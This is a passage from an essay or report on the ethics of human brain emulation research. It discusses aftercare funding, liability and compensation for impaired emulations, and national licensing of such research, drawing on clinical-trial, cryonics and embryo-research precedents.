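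Another reply is to set a time limit, as doctors sometimes do in intensive care. They agree with the family to try life support for a certain number of days and withdraw it if the patient hasn't improved. This would suit an emulation that shows no sign of awareness, and the team would keep a saved state, so it could correct a mistake later. A time limit wouldn't justify stopping an emulation that wants to continue. Intensive care units sometimes have to choose between patients when beds are short, but a sponsor can avoid that choice because it decides whether to create the next emulation.

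The best reply is to start no emulation that the sponsor can't afford to maintain. Every impaired emulation would then have funding. But the emulations are hard to count. If a team starts a new one every time it changes a setting, 200 changes could leave 200 saved states, each of which might be someone. Carboncopies lists discarding imperfect emulations during model selection among the field's ethical problems. The sponsor should have to reserve money for every new start of a complete human model, which would also give the team a reason to correct a paused emulation instead of starting again.

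This rule would slow the research. In a blog post about Second Sight, Sandberg similarly objects that aftercare duties for implants could burden companies with liabilities and delay new devices. Such delays can leave living patients without treatment, but a volunteer whose brain is well preserved can wait, so the objection is weaker against a rule for emulations.

### A plan for aftercare

The following budget is invented. It covers one emulation running at normal speed after the study ends, and its total is $500,000 a year.

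| Need | What the plan provides | Yearly cost |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A main computer, a spare at another site, power, and regular replacement of both | $150,000 |
| Maintenance and migration | Engineers on call, who also move the emulation to new software before the old version becomes obsolete | $150,000 |
| Company | Visits and calls, paid companions if friends and family fall away, and upkeep of the simulated surroundings | $70,000 |
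| Privacy | Encryption, security tests and a log of everyone who looks at the emulation's data | $30,000 |
| Repair | A yearly review of new methods, whose offers the emulation may refuse | $50,000 |
| Oversight | A part-time advocate and an outside audit | $50,000 |

Moving the emulation to a new system is the riskiest routine task, because a small difference in how that system does arithmetic could change how the emulation thinks. Running the old and new versions side by side would reveal such a change, but it would also create a second emulation. Engineers should instead test each new system with animal emulations and small pieces of the human model.

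The plan also has to work if the sponsor goes bankrupt. Sandberg observes that saying a company has a moral duty to support its implants achieves little if the company no longer has the means. He suggests open interfaces between systems and a strong right to repair, which would give others the technical information they need.

For an emulation, the trust that pays the advocate should hold the aftercare money, the saved states and a complete copy of the software. If they belonged to the sponsor, its creditors might claim them. Proprietary parts were one reason Patient R's husband couldn't buy her implant, so the trust also needs a licence to use the software. A second organisation that meets the conditions for a new host should agree in advance to take over, and show every year that it still meets them.

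### How much to set aside

Suppose the trust earns 3% a year after inflation and makes each payment at the end of the year. The sum it needs for 20 years is:

$500,000 × (1 − 1.03⁻²⁰) ÷ 0.03 ≈ $7.4 million

To run the emulation indefinitely, the trust can spend only what it earns, so it needs $500,000 ÷ 0.03, or about $16.7 million. That is little more than twice the cost of funding it for 20 years, because the additional $9.2 million, left invested, would grow to $16.7 million by the end of the 20 years.

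These sums depend heavily on the return. Running the emulation indefinitely would take $25 million at a 2% return and $50 million at 1%. If the trust started with $16.7 million and immediately lost 30% in a market crash, it would run out of money after about 41 years unless it cut its spending.

An expense of $16.7 million per emulation is minor for a project that may cost tens of billions of dollars. It becomes serious if the team keeps starting new emulations, since 200 would require $3.3 billion.

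The least certain figure is the $150,000 for hardware. The 14,000 graphics processors in the Fudan run would cost about $123 million a year at an assumed price of $1 an hour each. If cost rises in proportion to speed, running that model at normal speed instead of 1/120 of it would cost roughly 100,000 times the hardware budget in the table. The plan therefore depends on computing becoming far cheaper. If the price hasn't fallen enough by the time the scan is ready, the sponsor should wait.

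Storage would cost far less than running the emulation. At an invented $5,000 a year, about $167,000 would pay for it indefinitely, and the trust should keep that sum separate as a last reserve. But pausing the emulation would save the trustees 99% of their costs. Any money left over should go to the care of other emulations, so that neither the trustees nor the sponsor profits from a pause or a deletion.

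### Frozen bodies and retired chimpanzees

Cryonics organisations have faced the problem of paying for indefinite care since the 1960s. Some early groups relied on relatives to keep paying for storage, and most of the first people they froze eventually thawed, including the nine in the Californian vault. Alcor instead collects the money in advance, often through life insurance. In 1997 it set up a separate Patient Care Trust to protect the storage money from its other expenses. There is no public report of Alcor thawing anyone for lack of funds since then.

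That is a better record than the implant companies have, but it covers only a few decades and a much easier task. A frozen body needs liquid nitrogen and a secure building, but not company or new software, and it can't be unhappy with its care. The cryonics trust is therefore a good model for holding the money, but offers little guidance on looking after an emulation that is awake.

The American sanctuary system for retired research chimpanzees comes closer to that. Congress created it in 2000 for chimpanzees that federal researchers no longer needed, and the main sanctuary, Chimp Haven in Louisiana, took in its first residents in 2005. The government pays about three-quarters of the running costs, and the charity raises the rest. By law, nobody may kill a retired chimpanzee unless it is in the animal's best interests. In 2007 Congress also removed an exception that had let researchers take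 some retired chimpanzees back for studies.

Several hundred chimpanzees have retired there and live in social groups. But Congress had capped total spending at $30 million, and in November 2013, with the cap almost reached, it had to pass another law to continue the funding. Some chimpanzees never got there. In 2019 the NIH decided that 44 of them in New Mexico were too frail to move, and in 2022 a federal judge ruled that refusing to transfer them broke the law.

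An emulation needs its care funded in advance, as at Alcor, and the same legal protection that retired research chimpanzees have against being killed or sent back to research. The trust's founding document could include both prohibitions. It should also plan for the emulation to run indefinitely rather than for 20 years. The government will eventually stop paying for the chimpanzees' care, because the NIH has stopped breeding them and the last ones will die, but an emulation's care has no such end date.

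## Who answers for a failed attempt, and who pays

The aftercare trust pays for the needs that all emulations share. An impaired emulation will need more, and someone may also have to answer for its impairment.

### Who is harmed and who could claim

| Failure | Who is harmed | Who could claim under present law |
|---|---|---|
| The volunteer dies and nothing runs | The volunteer, if she died early or someone carelessly ruined her brain | Her estate, mainly for breach of contract |
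| An impaired emulation suffers | The emulation | Probably nobody |
| Someone loses or unlawfully copies a sound emulation | The emulation, and any copy that runs | Whoever owns the saved states |
| The project harms relatives | For example, a husband whose secrets leak | The relatives themselves |

The estate's claim would probably be small. If a surgeon's carelessness ruined Ms A's brain, she lost only a chance of waking up, about 3% on the generous figures used earlier. Some American courts award damages for a lost chance of recovery in proportion to its size, but Britain's highest court refused to do so for a cancer patient in 2005. Both approaches concern living patients, but the surgeon would have started work after Ms A was legally dead.

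Relatives are in the best position to seek compensation because they are alive and can sue. Ms A's husband could bring a privacy claim over leaked secrets. A claim for the shock of watching the emulation panic would be harder, because courts restrict claims by people who witness an injury to another person, and the emulation may not count as a person.

### What the law requires now

American rules don't require anyone to compensate people injured in research. If a study involves more than minimal risk, the Code of Federal Regulations requires the consent form to explain whether compensation or treatment is available for injuries, but the form may say that neither is. Many institutions have their own compensation policies, but these vary, so two people with the same injury from the same trial may get different help at different hospitals.

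The European Union's Clinical Trials Regulation requires member states to have insurance, a guarantee or a similar arrangement to compensate anyone harmed by a clinical trial on their territory. It leaves the details to each country and covers only trials of medicines. The World Medical Association's Declaration of Helsinki has a wider scope, but its sentence on compensation and treatment doesn't specify who should pay or how much.

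France has a stricter rule. *Article L1121-10 of the French Public Health Code*, which French Business Law publishes in translation, requires the sponsor to compensate an injured participant unless it can prove that neither it nor anyone else involved in the research was at fault. The sponsor can't avoid paying by blaming an outsider or by pointing out that the participant withdrew. Its insurance has to accept first claims for at least ten years after the research ends. If the sponsor isn't liable, the victim may be able to get public compensation.

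### What happened after three failed trials

Jesse Gelsinger's family sued the University of Pennsylvania and several of the people involved. The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Gene therapy suit settled out of court* reported the settlement in November 2000. The law professor Robin Fretwell Wilson notes that the amount was sealed.

The sums that became public went to the government. In February 2005 the university agreed to pay $517,496 and a children's hospital in Washington agreed to pay $514,622 to settle allegations of false statements and claims, according to *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen's Death*, from the U.S. Attorney's Office for the Eastern District of Pennsylvania. The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Penn Pays to Settle Civil Suit in Gelsinger Case* quotes the agreement, in which the university and its researchers admitted nothing and said they had acted lawfully.

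Six men were injured in the London trial of the antibody TGN1412. TeGenero, the small German company that developed the antibody and sponsored the trial, filed for insolvency before anyone had considered the men's claims, as a lawyer for two of them complained in Irwin Mitchell's *Not Surprised says lawyer for the Northwick Park Trial victims*. The company had £2 million of insurance, or about £333,000 for each man.

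According to 4NI's *Drug trial victims offered £5,000*, TeGenero had earlier agreed to pay if the men accepted a "no-fault" procedure. The Pharma Letter's *TGN 1412 victims' lawyers hold talks with Parexel* reported that a year after the trial, each man had received only £10,000, and lawyers for four of them had begun talks with Parexel, the company that ran the trial.

The men eventually settled, but TeGenero's policy allowed a single final payment, and the settlement included nothing for illnesses that might develop later (Matthews and Baker, 2016, *Ten years after the 'Elephant Man' drug trial*). Guidelines published by the British drug industry in 2012 called for £5 million of joint cover and up to three years to report a claim. Matthews and Baker, whose firm represents claimants, say £5 million wouldn't be enough for even one catastrophically injured volunteer.

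There seems to be no public figure for what the Portuguese drug company Bial or its insurer paid over the Rennes trial of BIA 10-2474. The dispute over blame is better documented. Reuters' *French Prosecutors Open Probe into Fatal Drug Trial* (2016) reported that the French health ministry found Bial and Biotrial, the company that ran the trial, at fault "on several counts". After the newspaper Le Figaro revealed that dogs had died in the animal studies, Biotrial said that another Bial subcontractor had done those studies and that Biotrial had only carried out the trial, according to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essai clinique Rennes, Biotrial n'a pas fait les études sur les animaux*.

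In June 2016 the Paris prosecutor said the man who died had an undetected disease of the blood vessels in his head, which might explain his death (Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Essais cliniques de Rennes, le patient décédé avait une pathologie endocrânienne occulte*). Nearly a year after the death, the investigating judges appointed a panel of experts to re-examine the evidence.

### Why an emulation would struggle to sue

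Only a legal person can sue, and no court has recognised an emulation as one. Ms A's estate couldn't sue on its behalf, because an estate generally inherits only the claims the person had at death, and the emulation's distress came later.

The best way around this is for the sponsor to make its promises to someone who can sue. If the sponsor promises the trust a payment whenever the emulation shows a listed impairment, the trustee can collect it as an ordinary debt, without having to persuade a judge that software can suffer.

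Even the trust needs careful drafting, because the law normally requires a trust to have a beneficiary who can enforce it. Most American states make an exception for pet trusts. Many also allow trusts for a purpose, with no beneficiary, but often for only 21 years. Ms A's lawyers should choose one of the few states, such as Delaware, that set no limit.

The emulation would also have difficulty proving who caused the forgetting. One company may have preserved Ms A's brain, another scanned it, a third built the model and a fourth hosted it. Suppose the evidence leaves each with a 25% chance of being responsible. A civil court normally requires proof that a defendant more likely than not caused the harm, so the emulation would lose against all four, even if one of them was certainly careless.

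Courts sometimes relax this requirement. In a 1948 California case, two hunters fired carelessly and one of them hit a third man in the eye. The court made each hunter prove that the shot wasn't his. But both hunters had been careless, whereas three of the four companies may have done nothing wrong.

Scanning also destroys evidence, because once the tissue is gone, it may be impossible to tell whether a synapse was already damaged when the brain arrived or the microscope failed to record it. The companies should therefore agree on a quality check at each handover and have an independent party store sample images.

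The volunteer's illness is another possible cause. 1COR's *John Whitting KC and Emma-Louise Fenelon in landmark drug trial settlement* (2025) describes a confidential settlement that the High Court approved that April for a patient in a British drug trial. The case depended partly on how the drug had interacted with the patient's existing disease. Ms A's slurred speech would raise the same issue.

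Waivers are less of an obstacle, at least in regulated American research. *45 CFR 46.116* (2019) bans consent forms that make people give up their legal rights or release researchers from liability for negligence, and OHRP and FDA note that the FDA's rules contain the same ban. If the emulation is someone new, Ms A couldn't have given up its rights anyway.

But a privately funded sponsor might fall outside both sets of rules. The company that preserves the brain may also have a defence that doesn't depend on a waiver, because American laws on anatomical gifts generally protect people from being sued if they follow those laws or try to in good faith.

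### The objection that it would otherwise not exist

Even if the emulation's lawyers overcome these obstacles, the sponsor can argue that the emulation has lost nothing, because it wouldn't exist without the flawed attempt. This is the non-identity problem again. Courts have faced it in "wrongful life" claims, in which a disabled child sues a professional whose mistake led to the child's birth.

*Turpin v. Sortini* (1982) began when a hearing specialist told a Californian couple that their daughter Hope could hear normally, though she was deaf from a hereditary condition. Before they found out, they conceived a second daughter, Joy, who was also deaf. Joy sued, and the California Supreme Court refused to award damages for being born deaf rather than not being born, because no jury could assess them rationally. But it let her claim the extraordinary costs of her deafness, such as special teaching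 and hearing equipment.

The High Court of Australia awarded no damages in *Harriton v. Stephens* (2006). Alexia Harriton's mother had rubella during pregnancy, which her doctor failed to diagnose. She would have had an abortion if she had known. Alexia was born with severe disabilities and needed constant care. Damages for negligence depend on comparing the claimant's position with what it would have been if the defendant had taken reasonable care. The court held, by six to one, that this comparison is impossible when the alternative is never having existed. Justice Kirby dissented, arguing that courts regularly put figures on pain and the cost of care.

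Most courts that have considered wrongful life claims refuse them for the same reason as the Australian majority. Some judges have also worried that calling a disabled person's life an injury would devalue it. But New Jersey and Washington, like California, allow claims for extra costs, and in 2005 the Dutch Supreme Court let a disabled girl recover damages for her suffering as well.

An emulation might have a stronger case than either woman. Neither professional had caused the disability, which came from genes in one case and a virus in the other, whereas a careless modeller would have caused the emulation's. If the missing synapses are visible in the scan, a court could compare the emulation with the one a careful team would have built from the same scan. The sponsor could reply that the careful team's emulation would have been a different individual, but I doubt many judges would accept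 that defence from a careless company.

The comparison fails if nobody could have done better with Ms A's brain. The emulation's best hope would then be a court that followed *Turpin* and awarded the costs of care and repair.

Legislators could avoid the comparison, as the British Parliament did for fertility treatment in 1990. If a child is born disabled because clinic staff were careless in selecting, storing or using the embryo, sperm or eggs, the law treats the disability as damage caused by their mistake. Similar wording would work for emulations.

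### The EU's new product liability directive

The EU's new Product Liability Directive explicitly covers software and applies to products placed on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. A claimant has to show that a defective product caused damage, but not that anyone was careless. Courts can order companies to disclose evidence. They can also presume that a product was defective or that it caused the damage if the claimant shows that this is likely and technical complexity makes it excessively difficult to prove. Companies can't exclude their liability by contract.

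The directive would help with proof and waivers, but an emulation would still struggle to use it. It gives rights to natural persons, which in law means human beings. It excludes damage to the defective product itself, and a sponsor would say that the emulation is the product. It also covers only products supplied or used commercially, which may leave out a research model. Finally, manufacturers in most member states can defend themselves by showing that nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge available at the time, which would be unusually easy to show for a first attempt.

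A relative might have a better chance of compensation, because the directive covers medically recognised psychological harm. Ms A's husband could perhaps claim if a commercial emulation service caused him such harm.

### Three ways to pay

| | Fault-based liability | Strict liability of the sponsor | No-fault fund |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the claimant has to show | Who was careless, and that this caused the harm | That the study caused the harm | That a listed impairment or loss has occurred |
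| Who pays | The careless party or its insurer | The sponsor or its insurer | A trustee, from money deposited before the first run |
| Main weakness | Nobody pays for faults that careful people couldn't avoid | A bankrupt sponsor can't pay | Payment doesn't show who made a mistake |

Fault-based liability encourages care, but it suits emulation badly because most early failures may be nobody's fault. Under strict liability, the sponsor would pay no matter which company caused the problem, and could then recover the money from that company. This is fairer, since the sponsor chose the contractors and decided to start. But compensation is still limited by what the sponsor can pay. In the TGN1412 case, TeGenero's liability was worth little beyond its insurance.

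No-fault funds already exist for other injuries. Since 1988 the United States has compensated people for certain vaccine injuries without requiring them to show that the manufacturer did anything wrong. A small tax on each dose finances the fund. New Zealand pays for most accidental injuries regardless of fault, but it excludes people injured in trials run mainly for a manufacturer's benefit, so the manufacturer is expected to provide their cover.

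The best arrangement for a first emulation is a no-fault fund, with the sponsor strictly liable for anything the fund can't cover. The fund should be separate from the aftercare money. The trustee should be able to accept a payment without dropping other claims, which TeGenero's early offer apparently didn't allow.

Here is an invented budget for the fund. Repairing an impaired emulation costs $5 million. Extra care costs $200,000 a year, which takes about $6.7 million to fund indefinitely at a 3% return. Another $1 million covers distress and disputes, for a total of $12.7 million.

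If 40% of attempts produce an impaired emulation, as in the earlier example, the average cost is about $5.1 million per attempt. An insurer covering thousands of emulations could charge roughly that, plus its expenses. But a fund for a single emulation needs the full $12.7 million, because it can't spread the cost of an impaired emulation across healthy ones. That is about 0.13% of the cost of a $10 billion project.

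If the emulation is lost, the deposit should go to the care of other emulations rather than back to the sponsor. Otherwise losing an impaired emulation would be cheaper for the sponsor than caring for it.

### Holding people to account

A fund can pay for a repair without anyone admitting a mistake, so discipline needs a separate procedure. The team should have to report any serious harm to the review board within 24 hours. If the emulation has been running faster than normal speed, 24 hours may be too long, so the report should be automatic. An outside investigator should then publish the cause.

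Before each stage, a named person should sign a statement that the stopping rules and safeguards are in place. If the statement is false, that person should lose the right to run emulations. The FDA, the American drug regulator, has a similar power, and late in 2000 it moved to disqualify James Wilson, who had led the trial in which Gelsinger died. A bioethicist quoted in The Daily Pennsylvanian's *FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher* (2000) called disqualification the "death penalty, of sorts, for researchers". The Badger Herald reported that a settlement in 2005, more than five years after Gelsinger's death, barred Wilson from human clinical research until 2010. He could still do laboratory work. An emulation company should lose its licence while the investigation is under way, not years later.

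Criminal law should be reserved for the worst conduct. On 1 October 2026 a Paris court sentenced the pharmacist Jean-Bernard Fourtillan to four years in prison in his absence, according to Social Mag's *Ce professeur de 82 ans menait des essais cliniques secrets* (2026). His offences included fraud and unauthorised research on people. He had tested patches for Parkinson's and Alzheimer's disease on nearly 400 people at an abbey near Poitiers. Daumas reports in *Essai clinique sauvage* that only five of them joined the case as civil parties, and that most still believed in him.

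An emulation might be loyal to the people who run it, so prosecution shouldn't depend on the emulation making a complaint. The simplest offence would be running a complete human brain emulation without approval, because prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone suffered. Existing hacking laws would cover a thief who copied or deleted an emulation, but they protect the computer's owner, so a sponsor that deleted its own emulation probably wouldn't be breaking them.

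### Ms A's case

The forgetting that appeared on day 3 is on the list of impairments, so the trustee releases money for the investigation and repair without waiting to learn the cause.

Three weeks later the advocate's analyst finds that the reconstruction software missed synapses visible in the images. The sponsor has to refill the fund before the next session, and may sue the software supplier. If the supplier is bankrupt, the sponsor bears the loss.

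The slurring matches Ms A's last recordings, so it counts as a symptom of her illness rather than an injury from the study. The aftercare trust, not the fund, therefore pays for help with speech. The fund also puts a fixed sum, say $50,000, into an account that the emulation can spend as it likes once it is able to decide. The money can't undo its fear, but it might buy a better simulated garden or more time with friends.

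Nobody has yet answered for the word-list session, in which the emulation asked twice for Ms A's husband and the examiner carried on. The session didn't cause the memory fault or create any repair costs, so the fund has nothing to pay. The investigator should still find out whether the examiner ignored the protocol or followed a bad one. If the examiner followed a bad protocol, whoever approved it is responsible.

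### The case against a no-fault fund

Lawsuits can uncover facts that nobody would otherwise publish. Robin Fretwell Wilson writes that the Gelsingers' lawyer obtained internal university documents from a whistleblower during the litigation. Matthews and Baker say that only a three-year legal battle made the British regulator release everything it had known when it authorised the TGN1412 trial. If a fund had quickly paid both sets of claimants, they might never have sought this information. An outside investigator with full access to the records could replace some of this pressure to disclose, but probably not all of it. This is another reason to let the trustee sue after accepting a payment.

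A fund could also make harm seem acceptable because the sponsor has already paid for it. When some Israeli nurseries began fining parents who collected their children late, more parents came late, apparently because they saw lateness as something they could buy. A rich sponsor might treat $12.7 million as the price of an impaired emulation. Personal penalties would help, since the sponsor can't cover those in advance.

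The fairness objection is harder to answer. An emulation that might feel nothing would have guaranteed cover, while an American injured in an ordinary drug trial might have none. A partial reply is that the injured American may have health insurance, public benefits and the right to sue, which the emulation lacks. But some injured volunteers also have no insurance and no realistic chance of winning in court, and they could reasonably ask why a review board demanded more for a computer model than for them.

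## Who should review the research

The board that approved Ms A's study has to judge the animal data, appoint the advocate, check the money in the trusts and rule on a paused emulation within days. An American review board may have only five members, and many members review research alongside other jobs. A board can invite outside specialists, but they can't vote. The United States has about 2,300 boards, more than four times the number of people worldwide who work directly on brain emulation, so most boards could never recruit one of these people, let alone one with no ties to the sponsor.

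A local board also has little power outside its own institution. It can suspend a study it approved, but it can't search a data centre, fine a company or stop a sponsor from taking a rejected plan elsewhere. A national body could do all of this if the law gave it the power, and it would see the results of every project instead of one.

### The American gene-therapy committee

The longest American trial of national research review began in 1974, when NIH set up the Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC) to advise on experiments that combine DNA from different sources. NIH's 1976 guidelines required funded institutions to create local biosafety committees. These need at least five members, two of them from outside the institution, according to *Biosafety, biosecurity, and bioethics*. The laboratory work proved generally safe. The RAC then found a new role in 1983 and 1984, reviewing proposals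 to transfer genes into people, according to *Governing Heritable Human Genome Editing*.

Its first such review was slow and public. One of the researchers recalls in *Immersion in the search for effective cancer immunotherapies* that the committee split in 1988 and NIH's director asked for unanimity. After seeing more data, the members approved the plan 13 to 0, with one abstention. A campaigner then announced a lawsuit over the review, and the team couldn't treat its first patient until May 1989.

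The guidelines didn't have the force of law, but *Innovation in biosafety oversight* explains that an institution receiving any federal money for this kind of research must follow them in all such work, even if it is privately funded. A similar condition on emulation grants would cover a university's commercial partnerships, but not a company that took no public money.

National review did not prevent Jesse Gelsinger's death. The RAC approved his trial in 1995 after the team agreed to inject the virus into a vein rather than directly into the liver. The FDA later reversed that change, and nobody told the RAC. After Gelsinger died, NIH learned of 691 serious adverse events in trials using similar viruses. Researchers had reported only 39 of them to NIH as its rules required. A national review body can miss the dangers it was set up to catch if it shares authority with another regulator and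 relies on researchers to report problems in their own trials.

The committee's role then shrank as gene therapy became routine. *How Gene Therapy Research Has Evolved and the Future of Oversight* (Finch and Gostin, 2026) describes rules introduced in 2016 that reserved the committee's review mainly for protocols with unknown risks, animal data from a model of unknown value, or a delivery method whose toxic effects were little known. Only about 1% of protocols qualified. NIH argued in *Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Research* (2018) that these reviews should end because researchers were sending the same documents to two agencies, a public registry of trials now existed, and very few protocols had merited the committee's attention. In April 2019, NIH stopped registering gene-transfer protocols and renamed the committee, which would now discuss new biotechnologies in general (NIH, 2019).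 In May 2025, the committee's members learned that the government was closing it as an efficiency measure.

This history is a poor argument against national review of emulation. A first human emulation would meet the first two of the 2016 criteria, and the RAC closed only after most of its subject had become familiar over three decades. Finch and Gostin also point out that local boards have limited capacity for ethical questions and that the FDA has no power to consider concerns about values. They want a standing public body with enough money to meet continuously.

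### Other precedents

Britain's Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA) is much stronger. Under a 1990 law, nobody in a public or private laboratory may do research on a human embryo outside the body without a licence from the HFEA. The authority inspects laboratories and can suspend or revoke licences. Working without a licence can lead to two years in prison, and keeping an embryo beyond 14 days can lead to ten. Neither the chair nor the deputy chair may be a doctor or an embryo researcher. Scientists also need approval from an ordinary ethics committee, so local and national review can work together.

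Strict licensing hasn't stopped embryo research. In 2016, for example, the HFEA allowed a London team to edit genes in human embryos. But the HFEA has misused its powers at least once. In 2007 the High Court ruled that the warrants it had used to search two London fertility clinics were unlawful. Ministers proposed abolishing the HFEA in 2010 but later dropped the plan.

Britain's Xenotransplantation Interim Regulatory Authority advised ministers from 1997 on proposals to put animal tissue into people, but it had no statutory basis. The government closed it in December 2006 because few proposals were arriving and it thought ordinary ethics committees and the medicines regulator could handle them. About 15 years later, David Bennett received a pig heart. An emulation authority could easily be closed early too, because it might wait decades for its first application.

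The United States tried local specialist review for stem-cell research. In 2005 the National Academies, which advise the US government on science, recommended that institutions working with human embryonic stem cells set up oversight committees that included scientists, ethicists, lawyers and a member of the public, and many universities did. The committees knew far more about the field than an ordinary board, but their members were still reviewing their colleagues' work. Some universities later closed their committees, after federal guidelines and a national registry of approved cell lines had replaced much of their checking.

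A little-used American procedure for research on children may be the best model for dividing the work of review. If a study is too risky for a local board to approve but might help with a serious problem affecting children, the board can refer it to the federal health secretary, who consults an expert panel and invites public comment before deciding. In 2004 one such panel reviewed a proposal to give healthy children a single dose of a stimulant and compare their brain scans with those of children with attention deficit disorder. The panel supported the study with changes. A local board could likewise review Ms A's interviews and memory tests, then refer the scan and the emulation to a higher authority.

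### Chomanski's case against a single authority

Chomanski would expect a national authority to disappoint. His argument starts from how completely an emulation depends on whoever runs it. On his account, people are less vulnerable if several independent providers can meet their need, if the need is less vital, or if the provider has less freedom to refuse. An emulation is vulnerable in all three respects, because one sponsor controls its computer, its surroundings and its survival.

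Adults choose to make themselves vulnerable when they fall in love or board a plane, and their friends can't usually end their lives at will. An emulation can't agree to its dependence before it exists, and it may remain as dependent as a small child for its whole life despite having an adult's mind. Chomanski's story of Balthasar and the genie suggested that creating such dependence is acceptable only among people who won't abuse it. Real scientists are neither perfectly good nor cruel, so institutions must protect emulations by giving scientists selfish reasons to behave well.

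The difficulty is that regulators are no better than scientists. Chomanski works through the obvious safeguards:

- Licensing invites political capture, especially if creating emulations brings money or prestige.
- Monitoring has a weak record with children, since several studies found that mandatory reporting and child-protection investigations had no effect on children's wellbeing.
- Nobody has good criteria for telling whether review boards protect the people in studies.
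- Voters could in theory hold regulators to account, but most know little about policy and may not care about emulations.

He therefore proposes letting emulations choose their protectors, so that a protector that fails them loses them as clients and nobody has to be kind for the system to work. If emulations could work and earn money, they would pay for protection, and companies would compete to sell it. Each company would have a reason to watch how its rivals treated their clients, because any neglected emulation would be a potential customer. Emulations might also choose their citizenship, so that governments would compete for their taxes by treating them well.

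Chomanski presents this as a sketch, and it fits a first emulation badly. Ms A's emulation has no income on day 3 and can't remember a contract. It could compare protection companies only if the sponsor let it talk to them. With only one emulation in existence, there would be no market. Governments would also be more likely to compete for the sponsor than for the emulation, because the sponsor has billions to spend and can move before the emulation exists. The sponsor might well prefer weaker rules.

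He concedes a similar problem for emulated animals, which can't make contracts or easily communicate their choices. He suggests letting outsiders sue on behalf of an abused animal emulation and keep part of the damages. This would suit an impaired human emulation too. He admits that it would reward people for finding abuse rather than preventing it, so he imagines liability insurers with a financial interest in stopping abuse early.

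### Why the first licence should come from one body

American review boards already compete with each other, and the competition doesn't always favour research subjects. In 2009 undercover investigators from the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, sent a fictitious plan for testing a surgical gel to three commercial boards. Two rejected it and one approved it unanimously. The FDA had considered making sponsors tell each board about earlier reviews, but dropped the idea in 2006.

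A sponsor that can ask several boards needs only one to approve its study. If each board had a 10% chance of wrongly approving a dangerous emulation study, and their errors were independent, a sponsor that asked ten boards would have about a 65% chance of getting approval (1 − 0.9¹⁰). Chomanski proposes switching providers when protection is bad, but switching comes too late for a volunteer whose brain has already been sliced up, or for an emulation whose saved states are already circulating.

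A single authority has the opposite weakness, since one captured or timid regulator could get every decision wrong. Chomanski's criticism is a good reason to limit the authority's monopoly to irreversible decisions, such as scanning the brain, starting the first run and allowing copies. Once an emulation is stable and able to choose, it should have several approved hosts to choose from, which would make it less vulnerable by Chomanski's measure.

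### Existing rules and proposals

No existing framework makes anyone responsible for licensing an emulation. The international and Chinese rules in the table are the ones Zhao and Lin describe.

| Framework | What it covers | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| UNESCO recommendation on neurotechnology, November 2025 | Principles to protect mental integrity and freedom of thought | Binding force, and any body able to halt a study |
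| China's brain-interface guidelines, 2024 | General principles, including minimum harm, autonomy, privacy and fairness | A plan for implants that have become part of the user's life |
| China's neurotechnology guidelines, July 2025 | Collecting and analysing brain data, and altering brain activity, in medical research on people | Research with no living human subject |
| China's review guidelines, January 2026 | Standards for reviewing clinical studies of brain interfaces, with or without surgery | Anything that isn't a brain interface |

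These rules would help protect Ms A while the team recorded her brain activity. They cover technology used on living people, so applying them to the emulation would require as loose a reading as applying the Common Rule. China has also made brain interfaces a strategic industry in its current five-year plan, and in March 2026 it approved what Zhao and Lin describe as the world's first invasive interface for clinical use. Because the government is promoting the technology, it may find it hard to halt a prominent project.

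Since December 2023, China's general research-ethics rules have required a second expert review for a short list of high-risk work, including trials of implanted brain interfaces for neurological and psychiatric illness. Adding models of whole human brains to such a list would be much quicker than creating an agency.

Oversight of brain organoids is at an earlier stage. The International Society for Stem Cell Research decided in 2021 that organoid research didn't yet need specialist review, because there was no evidence that organoids could feel pain or be conscious. Kataoka and colleagues support precautions where consciousness is uncertain, and an international standard for any test that can detect it. They also argue that a donor's consent may not be valid if the research would harm a conscious organoid, since nobody has a right to consent to a third party being harmed. In November 2025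 a group of scientists and ethicists, including the Stanford neuroscientist Sergiu Pașca, called in the journal *Science* for a continuing international process to monitor the field, though such a process couldn't order a laboratory to stop.

The Carboncopies Foundation, a nonprofit that promotes brain emulation, is writing the only framework devoted to the subject. The foundation's *Carboncopies Connect* (2025) explains that the work began partly because AI developers had often considered ethics only after releasing their products. The framework will examine researchers' continuing duties, patients' consent, fair access and effects on society. In a published summary, the foundation promises principles for safety review, transparency and accountability, but no thresholds, powers or penalties. In July 2026 its website still listed the full framework as upcoming.

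The Foundation also invites people to raise ethical concerns with its own ethics team. That is useful, but an organisation whose mission is to make emulation happen can't regulate it independently. The Foundation holds that an accurate reconstruction of a brain would have subjective experience, which gives it a strong reason to support outside regulation.

### A workable authority

The authority's remit should cover any attempt to run a model built from human brain scans, whoever pays for it and whether it reproduces one person or combines many. It needs a trigger that an inspector can check without a theory of consciousness. The thresholds here are invented:

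| Activity | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Running fewer than 1 million neurons | None |
| Running 1 million or more neurons, wired from synapse-level human scans | Notice 60 days ahead, so that the authority can ask for a full application |
| Scanning a whole human brain in order to run it | Licence before the scan |
| Running a whole human brain model | Licence for the first run and for each later stage |
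| Storing or hosting an emulation's saved states | Licence for each site |

A threshold based only on neuron count would have required review of the Fudan model, even though its wiring came from a coarse MRI scan. Also requiring synapse-level wiring would exclude it. A sponsor might try to exploit that exception by having software infer the wiring, so the authority should also be able to require review of any model that worries it.

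A review committee of eleven would be enough. Four members could be specialists in brain modelling, neurology, brain preservation and computer security, with at least two of them from abroad because the field is so small. The other seven, one of whom should be the chair, should have no career in emulation. They could include a judge, a nurse from a brain-injury ward and someone who has lived with locked-in syndrome. No member should have worked for or invested in a sponsor in the previous five years.

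Inspectors should be able to enter any licensed site without notice, read the logs and pause a run immediately. The authority would have to give written reasons within three days, and a tribunal would hear any appeal within 14 days. An individual emulation's advocate should also be able to appeal, since a regulator can wrongly refuse to halt a run. The emulation would stay paused until the ruling, unless it could decide for itself and wanted to keep running. The authority should have no power to order deletion.

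The legislature should fund the licensing authority, because an agency that depended on licence fees from one or two sponsors would be reluctant to reject their applications. The statute itself should ban unlicensed runs, so that if a later government closed the authority to save money, nobody could legally start an emulation until the government had created a replacement.

Auditors could also test the authority the way the Government Accountability Office tested commercial boards, by secretly submitting a fake plan for a dangerous study. They could do this every year or two and publish the results. These tests wouldn't prove that the authority's real decisions were good, but they would partly answer Chomanski's complaint that nobody can tell whether review works.

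### Moving the work abroad

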